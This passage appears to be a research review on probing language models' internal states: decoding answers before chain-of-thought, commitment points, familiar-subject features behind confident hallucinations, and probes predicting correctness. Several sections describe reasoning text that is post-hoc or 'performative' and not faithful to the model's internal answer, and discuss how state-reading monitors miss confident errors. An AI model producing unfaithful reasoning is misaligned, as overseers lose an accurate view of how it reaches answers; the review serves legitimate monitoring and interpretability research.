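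The evidence that the models use the early signal is weaker. Wong and colleagues copied the part of the state that the four-way probes read from one prompt into another. This had almost no effect on the answer at the line break after the options, and a strong effect only at the final opening bracket. They also used a simpler probe, applied to each option as it ends. In Llama, copying this probe's single direction restored 75% to 87% of the lost score for the original answer when they matched options by letter, but none of it when they matched them by content. This result is hard to reconcile with an account in which letters matter only at the end. The researchers suggest that the direction may help later attention connect an option to its letter.

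Their paper sometimes describes the probes' labels as the correct option and sometimes as the option the model chooses. On easy science questions these are probably the same option most of the time, so the experiment separates an option's position from its letter but doesn't separate the model's answer from the correct one.

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

Models now commonly write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before the answer. The last token of the prompt may then come hundreds of tokens before the answer, yet several groups have reported that a probe at that token can already read the final answer.

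Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They averaged the states at the end of the prompt separately for questions that the model later answered "yes" and "no", and took the difference:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

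The score for a new question is the cosine similarity between its state and $w$. The score's AUROC for predicting the model's final answer was at least 0.98 on two of the four tasks (spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour) and 0.81 to 0.96 on the sports task. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

These scores reflect the model's own answer rather than the correct one. On the anachronism questions, the probe predicted the smaller Gemma model's answers with an AUROC of 0.997. The model got 77% of these questions right, so a perfect readout of the correct answer would have reached only about 0.77, if the model's errors were split evenly between the two possible answers.

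Cox and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the direction represents "my answer is yes". When they converted it into vocabulary scores, the top-scoring words for the anachronism task expressed general concepts such as "impossible". They conclude that the probe detects a concept relevant to the task, which then determines the answer. So the probe may be detecting how implausible the model represents a sentence to be, which need not be a settled answer.

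The same experiments show that the answer often isn't settled at the start, even when it is almost perfectly readable. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models seldom needed the reasoning. But replacing it with a misleading argument changed more than half of the answers on the anachronism task for every model.

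Adding a multiple of $w$ to the states during generation often flipped the answer, more often than adding random directions of the same length. Sometimes the model made up a premise to support the new answer, for instance that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Cox and colleagues point out that they also applied the change where the model writes its final answer, so part of the effect may come from directly changing that last word. In the one reasoning-trained model they tried, they had some success decoding the answer but little success changing it.

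### How early, and on which questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the answer through the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, so the researchers used an *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each state so far and predicts the final answer from the weighted combination. They compared it with two other methods. One cut off the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. The other gave the text so far to a different language model, which judged whether an answer had emerged.

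On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the beginning, long before the text revealed a choice. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe and the text reader improved. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

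Even a confident early reading can be wrong about the final answer. One MMLU question asked for the output of a line of code in Python 3. The probe on DeepSeek-R1 at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, with confidence that reached 90%. At the 38th step, the model's reasoning took up the difference between the two versions, and the text and the probe's prediction changed together. Boppana and colleagues had trained the probe to predict the final answer, but here it tracked the answer the model favoured at the time.

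Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the moment at which the favourite stops changing. They forced an answer after every sentence of the reasoning and recorded the model's confidence in it, $p_i$. The sentence with the largest rise is the *commitment boundary*:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In gpt-oss-20b, on competition mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests that a single sentence usually settles the answer. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset. Some runs also contained confident *mid-guesses* that the model later abandoned, so a probe that correctly read a mid-guess would mispredict the final answer.

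The researchers also altered numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 61% after similar changes before it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because when they changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, leaving no further reasoning in which the model could catch the error. They had also kept only runs in which the model failed without reasoning and reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. This selection guarantees a substantial rise in confidence somewhere in the reasoning, but not a sudden one. Forcing an answer is itself an intervention, so the boundary reflects the answer the model would give if stopped, which may differ from the one it has settled on.

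### Questions that need the reasoning

Early decoding fails when the model has to work the answer out. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained readouts on twelve tasks, including parity, where the model must decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The readout's accuracy on parity stayed near chance (50%) until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. Xu and colleagues found early signals on easier tasks, but they describe these as a rough impression from pattern matching rather than a precise plan.

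Tests that don't use probes give similar results. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped Qwen 2.5 models partway through their reasoning on grade-school mathematics problems and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 14% after the second step, 27% after the third and 56% with the full reasoning. The models already had the answer after one step in fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved.

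How often the text and the internal state agree therefore depends heavily on the questions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the two at every reasoning step across nine models and seven benchmarks. On average, at 61.9% of steps the two agreed on whether the answer had arrived, but the rate ranged from 4% to 92% across combinations of model and benchmark. However, their internal signal is the probability that an early reading of the state gives to the *correct* answer. When a model is settling on a wrong answer, a low value shows only that the model does not favour the right one. This makes the measure a poor guide to commitment in the cases that a monitor needs to catch.

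Early readings may also reflect a default that the model later drops. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but Qwen recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used a second language model, trained to answer questions about another model's states, to read Qwen's state just before its recommendation. The second model answered "walk" in five of the six runs examined in which Qwen went on to recommend driving. It chose "walk" only 17% of the time on unrelated text, so the result isn't a simple bias towards that word. But Jo calls the evidence preliminary. It concerns one question, and the state was read so late that the second model may have been wrong about those runs. The method was also fragile. In a check where the second model's input included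 states from the recommendation itself, it recovered "walk" in 11 of 16 runs when Jo named both options in the query, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked an open question.

### The next word as a rival target

A model often names several candidates in its reasoning before choosing one. Suppose it is about to write "Chicago is where he lived later, but he was born in Honolulu". Just before "Chicago", the model's state must contain the information needed to produce that word. A probe that detects Chicago at this point has only predicted the next word, but the result could be mistaken for a sign that the model is settling on a wrong answer.

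Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested for this directly in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They used DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which a model follows rules to choose among several symmetrical candidates. They looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. At that token, they trained the same kind of small readout to predict the next candidate the model would mention ($M$) and, separately, its final answer ($F$). They used only puzzles that the model solved, so the final answer was always correct.

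In Qwen3.5-4B, the readout identified the next mention with an accuracy of .966, where chance was .234. From the same states, it identified the final answer with an accuracy of .221, where chance was .186. Han and colleagues subtract chance from each and call the difference the *emission gap*:

$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \big[\text{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}[1/(K-1)]\big] - \big[\text{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}[1/K]\big]$$

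$K$ is the number of candidates in a puzzle. The next mention is never the right answer at these positions, so a guesser chooses among $K-1$ candidates. The gap was .696 in Qwen3.5-4B and .575 in Llama-3.1-8B. It also appeared below the top layer, where the state has to predict the next token. In Qwen, the next mention was readable from layer 20 of 32 onwards, while the final answer stayed close to chance at every layer tested.

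The confound also affects claims about when a model decides. Sixteen tokens before Qwen first wrote its answer in the conclusion, the readout's accuracy in identifying the final answer was .182, which is chance. Accuracy rose to .393 four tokens before the answer and .857 one token before, then fell to .389 two tokens after it. This fall is hard to explain if the state holds a settled answer, though someone who saw only the rise might take it for the moment of decision.

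A weak readout might miss the final answer, so Han and colleagues tested theirs by planting a signal for that answer in the model's states. At a tenth of full strength, the planted signal raised the readout's accuracy from .221 to .317. The readout can therefore detect a fairly faint signal of this kind, but the model could encode its final answer in another form.

In an exploratory test, the researchers replaced one of these states, the one before a candidate, with the state before another candidate from the same run. The next mention switched to the other candidate 70% of the time, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. They warn that this does not establish that the final answer is insensitive to the state, because they had not set a threshold for that conclusion in advance. They also tried to steer the model along the probe's direction, but the experiment failed its control,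 so it supports no causal claim either way. Negative results of this kind are common. For example, in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could decode the carried digits in addition but could not reliably control the output by changing them.

### A counterexample on MMLU

The order reversed when Han and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with its reasoning mode turned on. They fixed the rules of this comparison in advance. They used the same kind of attention probe as Boppana and colleagues, trained it on MMLU-Redux, and tested it on 467 separate questions, including ones the model got wrong. They now defined the next mention as the first option letter in the next 64 tokens, and used every reasoning token where that letter differed from the final answer.

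| | DecisionDepth | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| Readout | One state at a time | Weighted combination of all states so far |
| Position | Just before the first wrong candidate | Every token where the next letter differs from the final one |
| Runs included | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
| Next mention, accuracy above baseline | .732 | .230 |
| Final answer, accuracy above baseline | .035 | .628 |

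The MMLU figures come from layer 22. At layer 31, the final answer again scored higher (.576) than the next mention (.173). The final answer was also readable before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter, at .402 above the baseline. Copying the most recently mentioned letter would have given only .175, so the probe was not just repeating recent text.

The 102 questions that Qwen answered wrongly are the most useful for telling the targets apart. On these, the probe for the final answer gave the model's own letter at a rate of .798 and the correct letter at .115, so it clearly followed the model's answer. A user who took the probe for a truth detector would usually get the model's wrong answer.

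The sizes of the MMLU figures are difficult to compare because the two targets are not equally hard to predict. The final answer stays constant throughout a run, while the next mention changes. Even always guessing the best single letter for each question would predict the next mention with an accuracy of only .577. Han and colleagues therefore don't treat the difference as a measure of how much information the state holds about each target.

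It is unclear what reverses the order, because the model, task, positions and readout all changed together. An attempt to test two models on both tasks under one protocol did not settle this, because the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. In an exploratory run on MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B favoured the final answer at one layer. The same model had shown the opposite order on DecisionDepth, so the choice of model is probably not the whole explanation. The difference between the tasks may also matter. Many MMLU questions require only recall, so the model may have an answer from the start, whereas on DecisionDepth it has to work the answer out and may not have a final one yet when it names the first wrong candidate. No experiment has tested this explanation.

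Han and colleagues recommend training a second probe at the same positions to predict the next mention, and reporting both scores. This takes little extra work, and it matters most for a monitor that reads a model's state while the model is still reasoning. Without the second probe, the monitor's user can't distinguish a model that is about to answer "Chicago" from one that is about to mention Chicago and reject it.

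## Familiar subjects and confident errors

When a user asks about a person the model has no information about, the model can either report this or generate a made-up answer. To report it reliably, the model needs some internal signal that the name is unfamiliar, and researchers have found one at the name's tokens. But the signal applies to the subject as a whole, and a model with a lot of information about Obama can still get his birthplace wrong.

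### Features for known and unknown subjects

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for this signal in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. By this rule, Obama could count as known even if the model gave his birthplace as Chicago.

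The researchers then checked which features were active at the last token of each name, and gave every feature $j$ a separation score:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

The two terms are the shares of known and unknown subjects on which the feature is active. Reversing the sign gives the score for detecting unknown subjects. A feature could score well just by responding to famous athletes, so the researchers took each feature's worst score across the four kinds of subject and chose the feature for which this was highest. In the smaller model, scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The feature chosen for unknown subjects was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and on a non-existent film, "20 Angry Men", while the one chosen for known subjects was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

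To test whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues added their directions to the states of the chat version of Gemma, at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. Adding the unknown-subject direction raised the smaller model's refusal rate to almost 100% on 100 questions about unknown subjects. Adding the known-subject direction lowered refusals slightly. In one case, the model invented details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, when they added the known-subject direction, though it had declined to answer without it. The model also refused a question about a well-known player when they added the unknown-subject direction.

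These additions were about twice as long as the state, so they show what the directions can do when applied very strongly. A second experiment is a better guide to their normal role. The researchers removed the unknown-subject direction from everything the model writes to its residual stream, and refusals fell sharply. The steering effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The unknown-subject direction also weakened the attention heads that carry facts from the name to the last position, so it seems to interfere with recall as well as encourage refusal.

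### How recognition switches off a refusal

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also traced the Dallas example, found a circuit that could explain these effects. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Features for unfamiliar names make them more active. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known subjects and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

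Interventions mostly supported the account. Activating the known-answer features during the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them during the Jordan question sometimes produced replies like "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interesting effects generally needed changes much larger than the features' ordinary activity. The researchers take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

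The circuit can misfire when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-subject and known-answer features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, none of the known-answer features were active and the model declined to name a paper.

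That is one traced error in one model, but it suggests how the Chicago error could happen. Obama's name could switch off the refusal, so that the model has to produce some city, and a strong association could then supply the wrong one.

### Recognising an unknown subject and answering anyway

Models also invent answers about subjects that their internal states clearly mark as unknown. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about 50 real subjects and 50 invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented subjects.

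The invented names often look invented, so spelling could account for some of that perfect score. But one attention head's output also separated obscure real subjects from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993.

Galeone and colleagues then compared the direction that detects an invented subject with a direction that produces refusals:

$$\cos(d_{\text{detect}}, d_{\text{refuse}}) = \frac{d_{\text{detect}} \cdot d_{\text{refuse}}}{\|d_{\text{detect}}\|\,\|d_{\text{refuse}}\|}$$

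A value of 1 would mean the two directions are identical, and unrelated directions in a space this large typically give values within a few hundredths of 0. The result was 0.12, and it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models from three families. However, the researchers built both directions from short lists of opening words. Both lists of cautious words include "I" and both lists of confident words include "The", so some of the small positive value may come from this overlap.

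Their second detection direction, the difference between the model's average states for invented and real subjects, avoids this problem. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.06. It separated invented subjects from real ones perfectly, but adding it to the model's states produced fewer refusals.

The angle doesn't predict what a model will do, though. Llama 3.2-1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about an invented subject, presumably through some mechanism that these directions don't capture.

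Two steering results appear to conflict. Ferrando and colleagues got almost 100% refusal by steering with a feature for unknown subjects. Later, in the same model, Galeone and colleagues took a feature that was active on 88% of invented subjects and no real ones and amplified it by up to 50 times, but refusals did not change. The depth of the features may explain the difference. Galeone's feature is at layer 22 of 26, by which point the attention heads have probably retrieved most of the facts, whereas Ferrando's best features came from the middle layers. This is a guess, because the two teams also used different steering strengths.

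### Sorting errors by their reliance on the subject

Recognition features can be used to detect errors about unfamiliar subjects, but not about famous ones. To measure how much this matters, Cheang and colleagues divided wrong answers into two classes according to how much the model had relied on the subject. Each of their 12,293 questions asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They excluded questions about locations, such as the one about Obama's birthplace, because an answer could be a city, a state or a country.

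For each question, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and compared the model's output probabilities before ($P$) and after ($P'$) using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(P,P') = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P'\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+P')$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. JS is zero if blocking the subject changes nothing, and it grows as the output shifts. The threshold was the average JS across the questions that the model answered correctly:

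| Class | Answer | Shift when the subject is blocked | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual association | Correct | Any | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucination | Wrong | Above the threshold | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucination | Wrong | Not above the threshold | 7,381 | 7,655 |

An unassociated hallucination is close to a blind guess, such as a plausible name for the father of someone the model has little information about. Blocking the subject makes little difference because the model hardly uses it.

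LLaMA's internal states were similar for associated hallucinations and correct answers. At the subject's tokens, the states had about the same norm in both classes, while those for unassociated hallucinations had norms about 5% smaller in the middle layers. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between last-position states was about 0.2 among correct answers, 0.2 among associated hallucinations, and 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations. The unassociated hallucinations are more alike because little information about the particular subject has reached the last position.

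Cheang and colleagues compared the last-position probe and page views with three other detectors, testing each on the two kinds of error separately. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested it on 200 of each. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

| What the detector uses | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| State at the subject's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 |
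| Attention from the last position to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| State at the last position | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral showed the same pattern, with 0.92 and 0.63 for the last position. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed gave 0.84 and 0.62 in both models. A model tends to repeat an associated hallucination each time it answers, so repeated sampling doesn't detect it very well.

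Training on a mixture of both kinds of error did not solve the problem. It left associated hallucinations harder to detect and lowered the AUROC for unassociated ones from about 0.9 to 0.8.

The researchers also tried to prevent errors with *refusal tuning*, which trains a model to decline questions it would get wrong and still answer those it would get right. After training on unassociated hallucinations, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It also refused 28% of the questions that led to associated hallucinations, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. Training directly on associated hallucinations raised the refusal rate for questions that led to them only to 33%.

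### How much of the result follows from the sorting?

This result may be circular, because Cheang and colleagues picked out associated hallucinations by their reliance on the subject and then found that the model relied on the subject when producing them. They accept this for the attention results, which they call expected. They reply that corrupting the states at the subject's tokens, or at the last position, also strongly changed the output for both correct answers and associated hallucinations. They regard this as independent validation because they didn't use those interventions to sort the answers.

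The reply only partly works. Corrupting the subject's state and blocking attention to it disrupt the same route, so an answer that changes under one will usually change under the other. The sorting may also favour confident answers, since a sharply peaked distribution can shift more than a flat one. Unassociated hallucinations are therefore easier to detect partly because of how the answers were sorted.

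The poor results for associated hallucinations are harder to dismiss. The sorting made these errors resemble correct answers in one respect, but it didn't remove any other traces of error from the model's states. The researchers trained new probes on exactly this class, and these could use any of those traces, but the best reached only 0.69. A different probe might do better, since these had 2,000 training examples and, at the last position, used only the last layer.

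*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) provides more helpful evidence. It groups questions by how often the names in the question and the answer occur together, without using the model's attention. As this co-occurrence increased, models gave wrong answers with more confidence and repeated them more consistently across ten runs. Every method tested for detecting wrong answers got steadily worse, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest co-occurrence.

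### The errors that pass

Associated hallucinations made up only 16% of LLaMA's errors overall, but they were concentrated among famous people. For the least-viewed subjects, 1% of answers were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. For the most-viewed subjects, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated hallucinations.

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 answers about these popular subjects. Assume that it flags 80% of unassociated hallucinations and 10% of everything else:

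| | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 520 | 140 | 340 |
| Assumed flag rate | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Flagged | 52 | 14 | 272 |
| Passed | 468 | 126 | 68 |

The monitor reduces the share of wrong answers from 48% of all answers to 29% of those that pass. But it also changes which errors the user sees. Associated hallucinations were 140 of the original 480 errors (29%), and they are 126 of the 194 errors that pass (about 65%).

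The flag rates are assumptions, but reasonable ones. At one setting, the last-position probe that Cheang and colleagues trained on unassociated hallucinations caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. That test covered subjects of all levels of fame, so the probe might catch a smaller share among popular subjects alone. The assumed 10% flag rate for associated hallucinations is somewhat pessimistic, because a probe may detect them slightly better than chance. If the monitor caught 30% of them, they would still make up 59% of the errors it missed. Using the refusal rates from the tuning experiment instead gives 62%.

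A test that pools all errors would hide this shift. In the example, the monitor catches 60% of errors overall, but 80% of one kind and 10% of the other. Cheang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two separately.

### Detectors that disturb the question

Two papers from 2026 report better results on confident errors. Both methods disturb the input and measure how the model responds, rather than reading a single undisturbed state.

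*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that offer two candidate answers. One asks whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the correct answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. The researchers suggest it did so because the record label is more strongly associated with him.

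Their detector starts from the model's preference for its chosen answer $y_c$ over the alternative $y_a$:

$$m(x) = \ell(y_c \mid x) - \ell(y_a \mid x)$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-probability of an answer, adjusted for its length. The detector replaces each keyword's input vectors in turn with an average vector and records the change in $m$. It then deletes an influential keyword and repeats the test on what remains. If the answer was wrong, deleting "Warner Bros. Records" should let the clue about the All-Stars move the model towards Stewart. If the answer was right, deleting the All-Stars clue should just leave the model unsure. A classifier learns to tell these patterns apart.

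The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists for which a separate check had shown that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct knew the relevant facts. On the same questions, methods that read internal states scored 0.57 to 0.73, and methods based on uncertainty scored 0.52 to 0.59. Without retraining, the classifier also reached 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. This is strong evidence that detectors can catch many confident errors that ordinary probes can barely detect.

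However, the method doesn't yet solve associated hallucinations. Tong and colleagues attributed only 57% of the errors in that set to a misleading association, and did not test the classes that Cheang and colleagues defined. The method also needs a second candidate answer, which another language model has to propose when the question is open-ended. The Obama question has little to remove besides his name and the word "born", and it doesn't make sense without his name.

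The second method, from Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, needs no alternative answer. It targets what they call *stubborn hallucinations*, wrong answers that a model gives consistently. The method adds random noise to the question's input vectors and checks how this affects the gradient $g$, which describes how small changes to the model's last layer would alter the probability of the answer it gave:

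$$S = \|g_{\text{clean}}\| \cdot \big(1 - \cos(g_{\text{clean}}, g_{\text{noisy}})\big)$$

A high score means that the gradient is large and that noise easily changes its direction. The idea is that many parts of the model support a well-learned fact, whereas an error the model keeps repeating comes from brittle memorisation. Among questions that Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B answered consistently, the score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78 on three datasets. It beat all six alternatives each time, though sometimes only by about 0.01.

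Liew and colleagues acknowledge that the score may also flag rare facts that the model has memorised correctly. The score may therefore partly measure familiarity again. The Chicago error would come from an association the model has seen very often, so the error might look as stable as a well-learned fact. Their experiments did not control for fame, so they can't rule this out.

For facts that are easy to look up, checking the answer against a source may work better. Tong and colleagues also tested a fact-checking model that compared both candidates with the scientists' full profiles. It reached 0.926 on the questions whose facts the language model had learned and 0.987 on the whole set, where the keyword method fell to 0.794.

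## Predicting correctness from the question alone

Several groups have tried to predict from the model's state at the end of the question whether it will answer correctly, before there is an answer to check against a source. For the Obama question, a useful probe would read the state at "of" and give a low score if the model were about to answer Chicago. But a probe that gave a high score to every question about American presidents would also be right most of the time.

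### A direction learned from trivia

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the state at the last token of each question, let the model answer and marked the answer right or wrong. At one layer in the second half of the network, they averaged the states for each group and took the difference:

$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top}w}{\|w\|}$$

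Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. The researchers computed $w$ from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to five other sets. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same trivia questions using only an embedding of the text, a vector that a separate OpenAI model produces. That classifier has no access to the model that answers. The AUROCs across the six models were:

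| Test questions | Direction in the model's state | Classifier on the question's text |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (school maths in words) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier did better than the direction for five of the six models, so most of the direction's performance there requires no access to the model's state. But the direction transferred far better than the text classifier to the new datasets on people, cities and sums, which is good evidence that it carries some information about the particular model.

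Transfer was weak for medals, except in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and it failed for GSM8K, even with more trivia questions. Directions trained on GSM8K itself did predict success there, so the states contain useful information about these problems, but along a different direction. The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly orthogonal to one another, apart from those for cities and people. If the models had one general representation of whether they will answer correctly, training on different subjects should have produced similar directions. Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that some directions capture cues specific to a dataset.

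The direction may be tracking familiarity even where it transfers well. The highest-scoring birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of its highest-scoring errors was giving A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. Milne is a famous writer, so this resembles the Chicago case, and a monitor using the score would have accepted the wrong answer. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" were at the low end of the scale. The researchers counted these replies as wrong, so part of the AUROC comes from predicting refusals, which a user can see without a probe.

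### Hard for people, hard for the model

Question difficulty is a second possible explanation for what looks like a signal about the answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 problems from American school mathematics competitions. They had two measures of difficulty, one based on the results of students who sat the competitions and the other on the model's own success rate over repeated attempts. They trained separate linear probes to predict each measure from the model's state just before it starts its answer.

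The table gives Spearman correlations for GPT-OSS-20B at its three reasoning settings. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when their order is identical. The baseline uses only weighted counts of the words in the problem.

| Target and method | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students, probe | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty for students, word counts | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
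| Model's success rate, probe | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, word counts | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Probes on the same states therefore predict a problem's difficulty for students well and its difficulty for the model less well. The two kinds of difficulty also differ more as the model reasons for longer. At every setting, the probe for the model's success predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did, so it was measuring more than human difficulty.

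Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes the model's success harder to predict from the initial state. This is plausible, since a long calculation can go wrong in ways the question doesn't reveal. But the success rates they try to predict also get noisier. They estimated GPT-OSS's success rate from only five attempts per problem, and a stronger model will solve many problems all five times, which leaves few differences to rank. The word-count baseline also performed worse, as we would expect if success rates had become harder to predict by any method.

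A similar caution applies to their AUROCs for predicting whether the most common of five answers would be right. These fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.64 at the high one, while accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. On AIME 2025, one of the test sets, the model got only two of 30 problems wrong at the high setting. A small nonlinear probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 at that setting, so at least some of the lost information may still be in the state.

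An estimate of difficulty is enough for some purposes. The researchers used their probes to choose among five combinations of model and reasoning setting for each problem. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS at its high setting and cost about 70% less. The probe can be useful here whether it detects a specific coming error or just a hard problem, because the remedy is the same.

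### How far topic alone can go

Suppose a model answers 500 geography questions with 90% accuracy and 500 biography questions about obscure people with 30% accuracy. A score that detects only the topic gives every geography question the same high value and every biography question the same low value.

| | Geography (high score) | Biography (low score) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 450 | 150 | 600 |
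| Wrong | 50 | 350 | 400 |

A right answer outranks a wrong one if the right answer is about geography and the wrong one is about a person. If both come from the same topic, they tie, and a tie counts as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{450}{600}\cdot\frac{350}{400} + \frac12\left(\frac{450}{600}\cdot\frac{50}{400} + \frac{150}{600}\cdot\frac{350}{400}\right) \approx 0.81$$

This is about as high as the scores Cencerrado and colleagues obtained on TriviaQA. Within either topic, every answer ties, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

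A monitor that passes only answers with high scores would raise accuracy from 60% across all answers to 90% among those it passes. But it would also pass all 50 geography errors and hold back 150 correct biographies. If users later asked only about geography, it would pass every answer.

A score can have this problem and still be well calibrated. A score is calibrated if, among the answers it rates at 70%, about 70% are right. In this example, a score of 90% for each geography question and 30% for each biography is perfectly calibrated, even though it contains no information about individual answers.

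### Topic in real benchmarks

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) found much the same pattern in ParaRel, a dataset of short factual questions on which Llama-3-8B's accuracy varies widely by topic. Seo, Lee and Yeo gave the questions to a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times smaller than Llama, and trained a classifier on its output to predict which questions Llama would get right. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.888 for a probe on Llama's own state, even though the encoder is too small to contain many facts and has no access to Llama.

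When no topic appeared in both training and testing, the encoder's AUROC fell to 0.576 and the probe's to 0.703. Most of the original result therefore depended on training and testing on the same topics. But the probe's lead over the encoder grew from 0.06 to 0.13, so the probe also used information that the text encoder could not supply.

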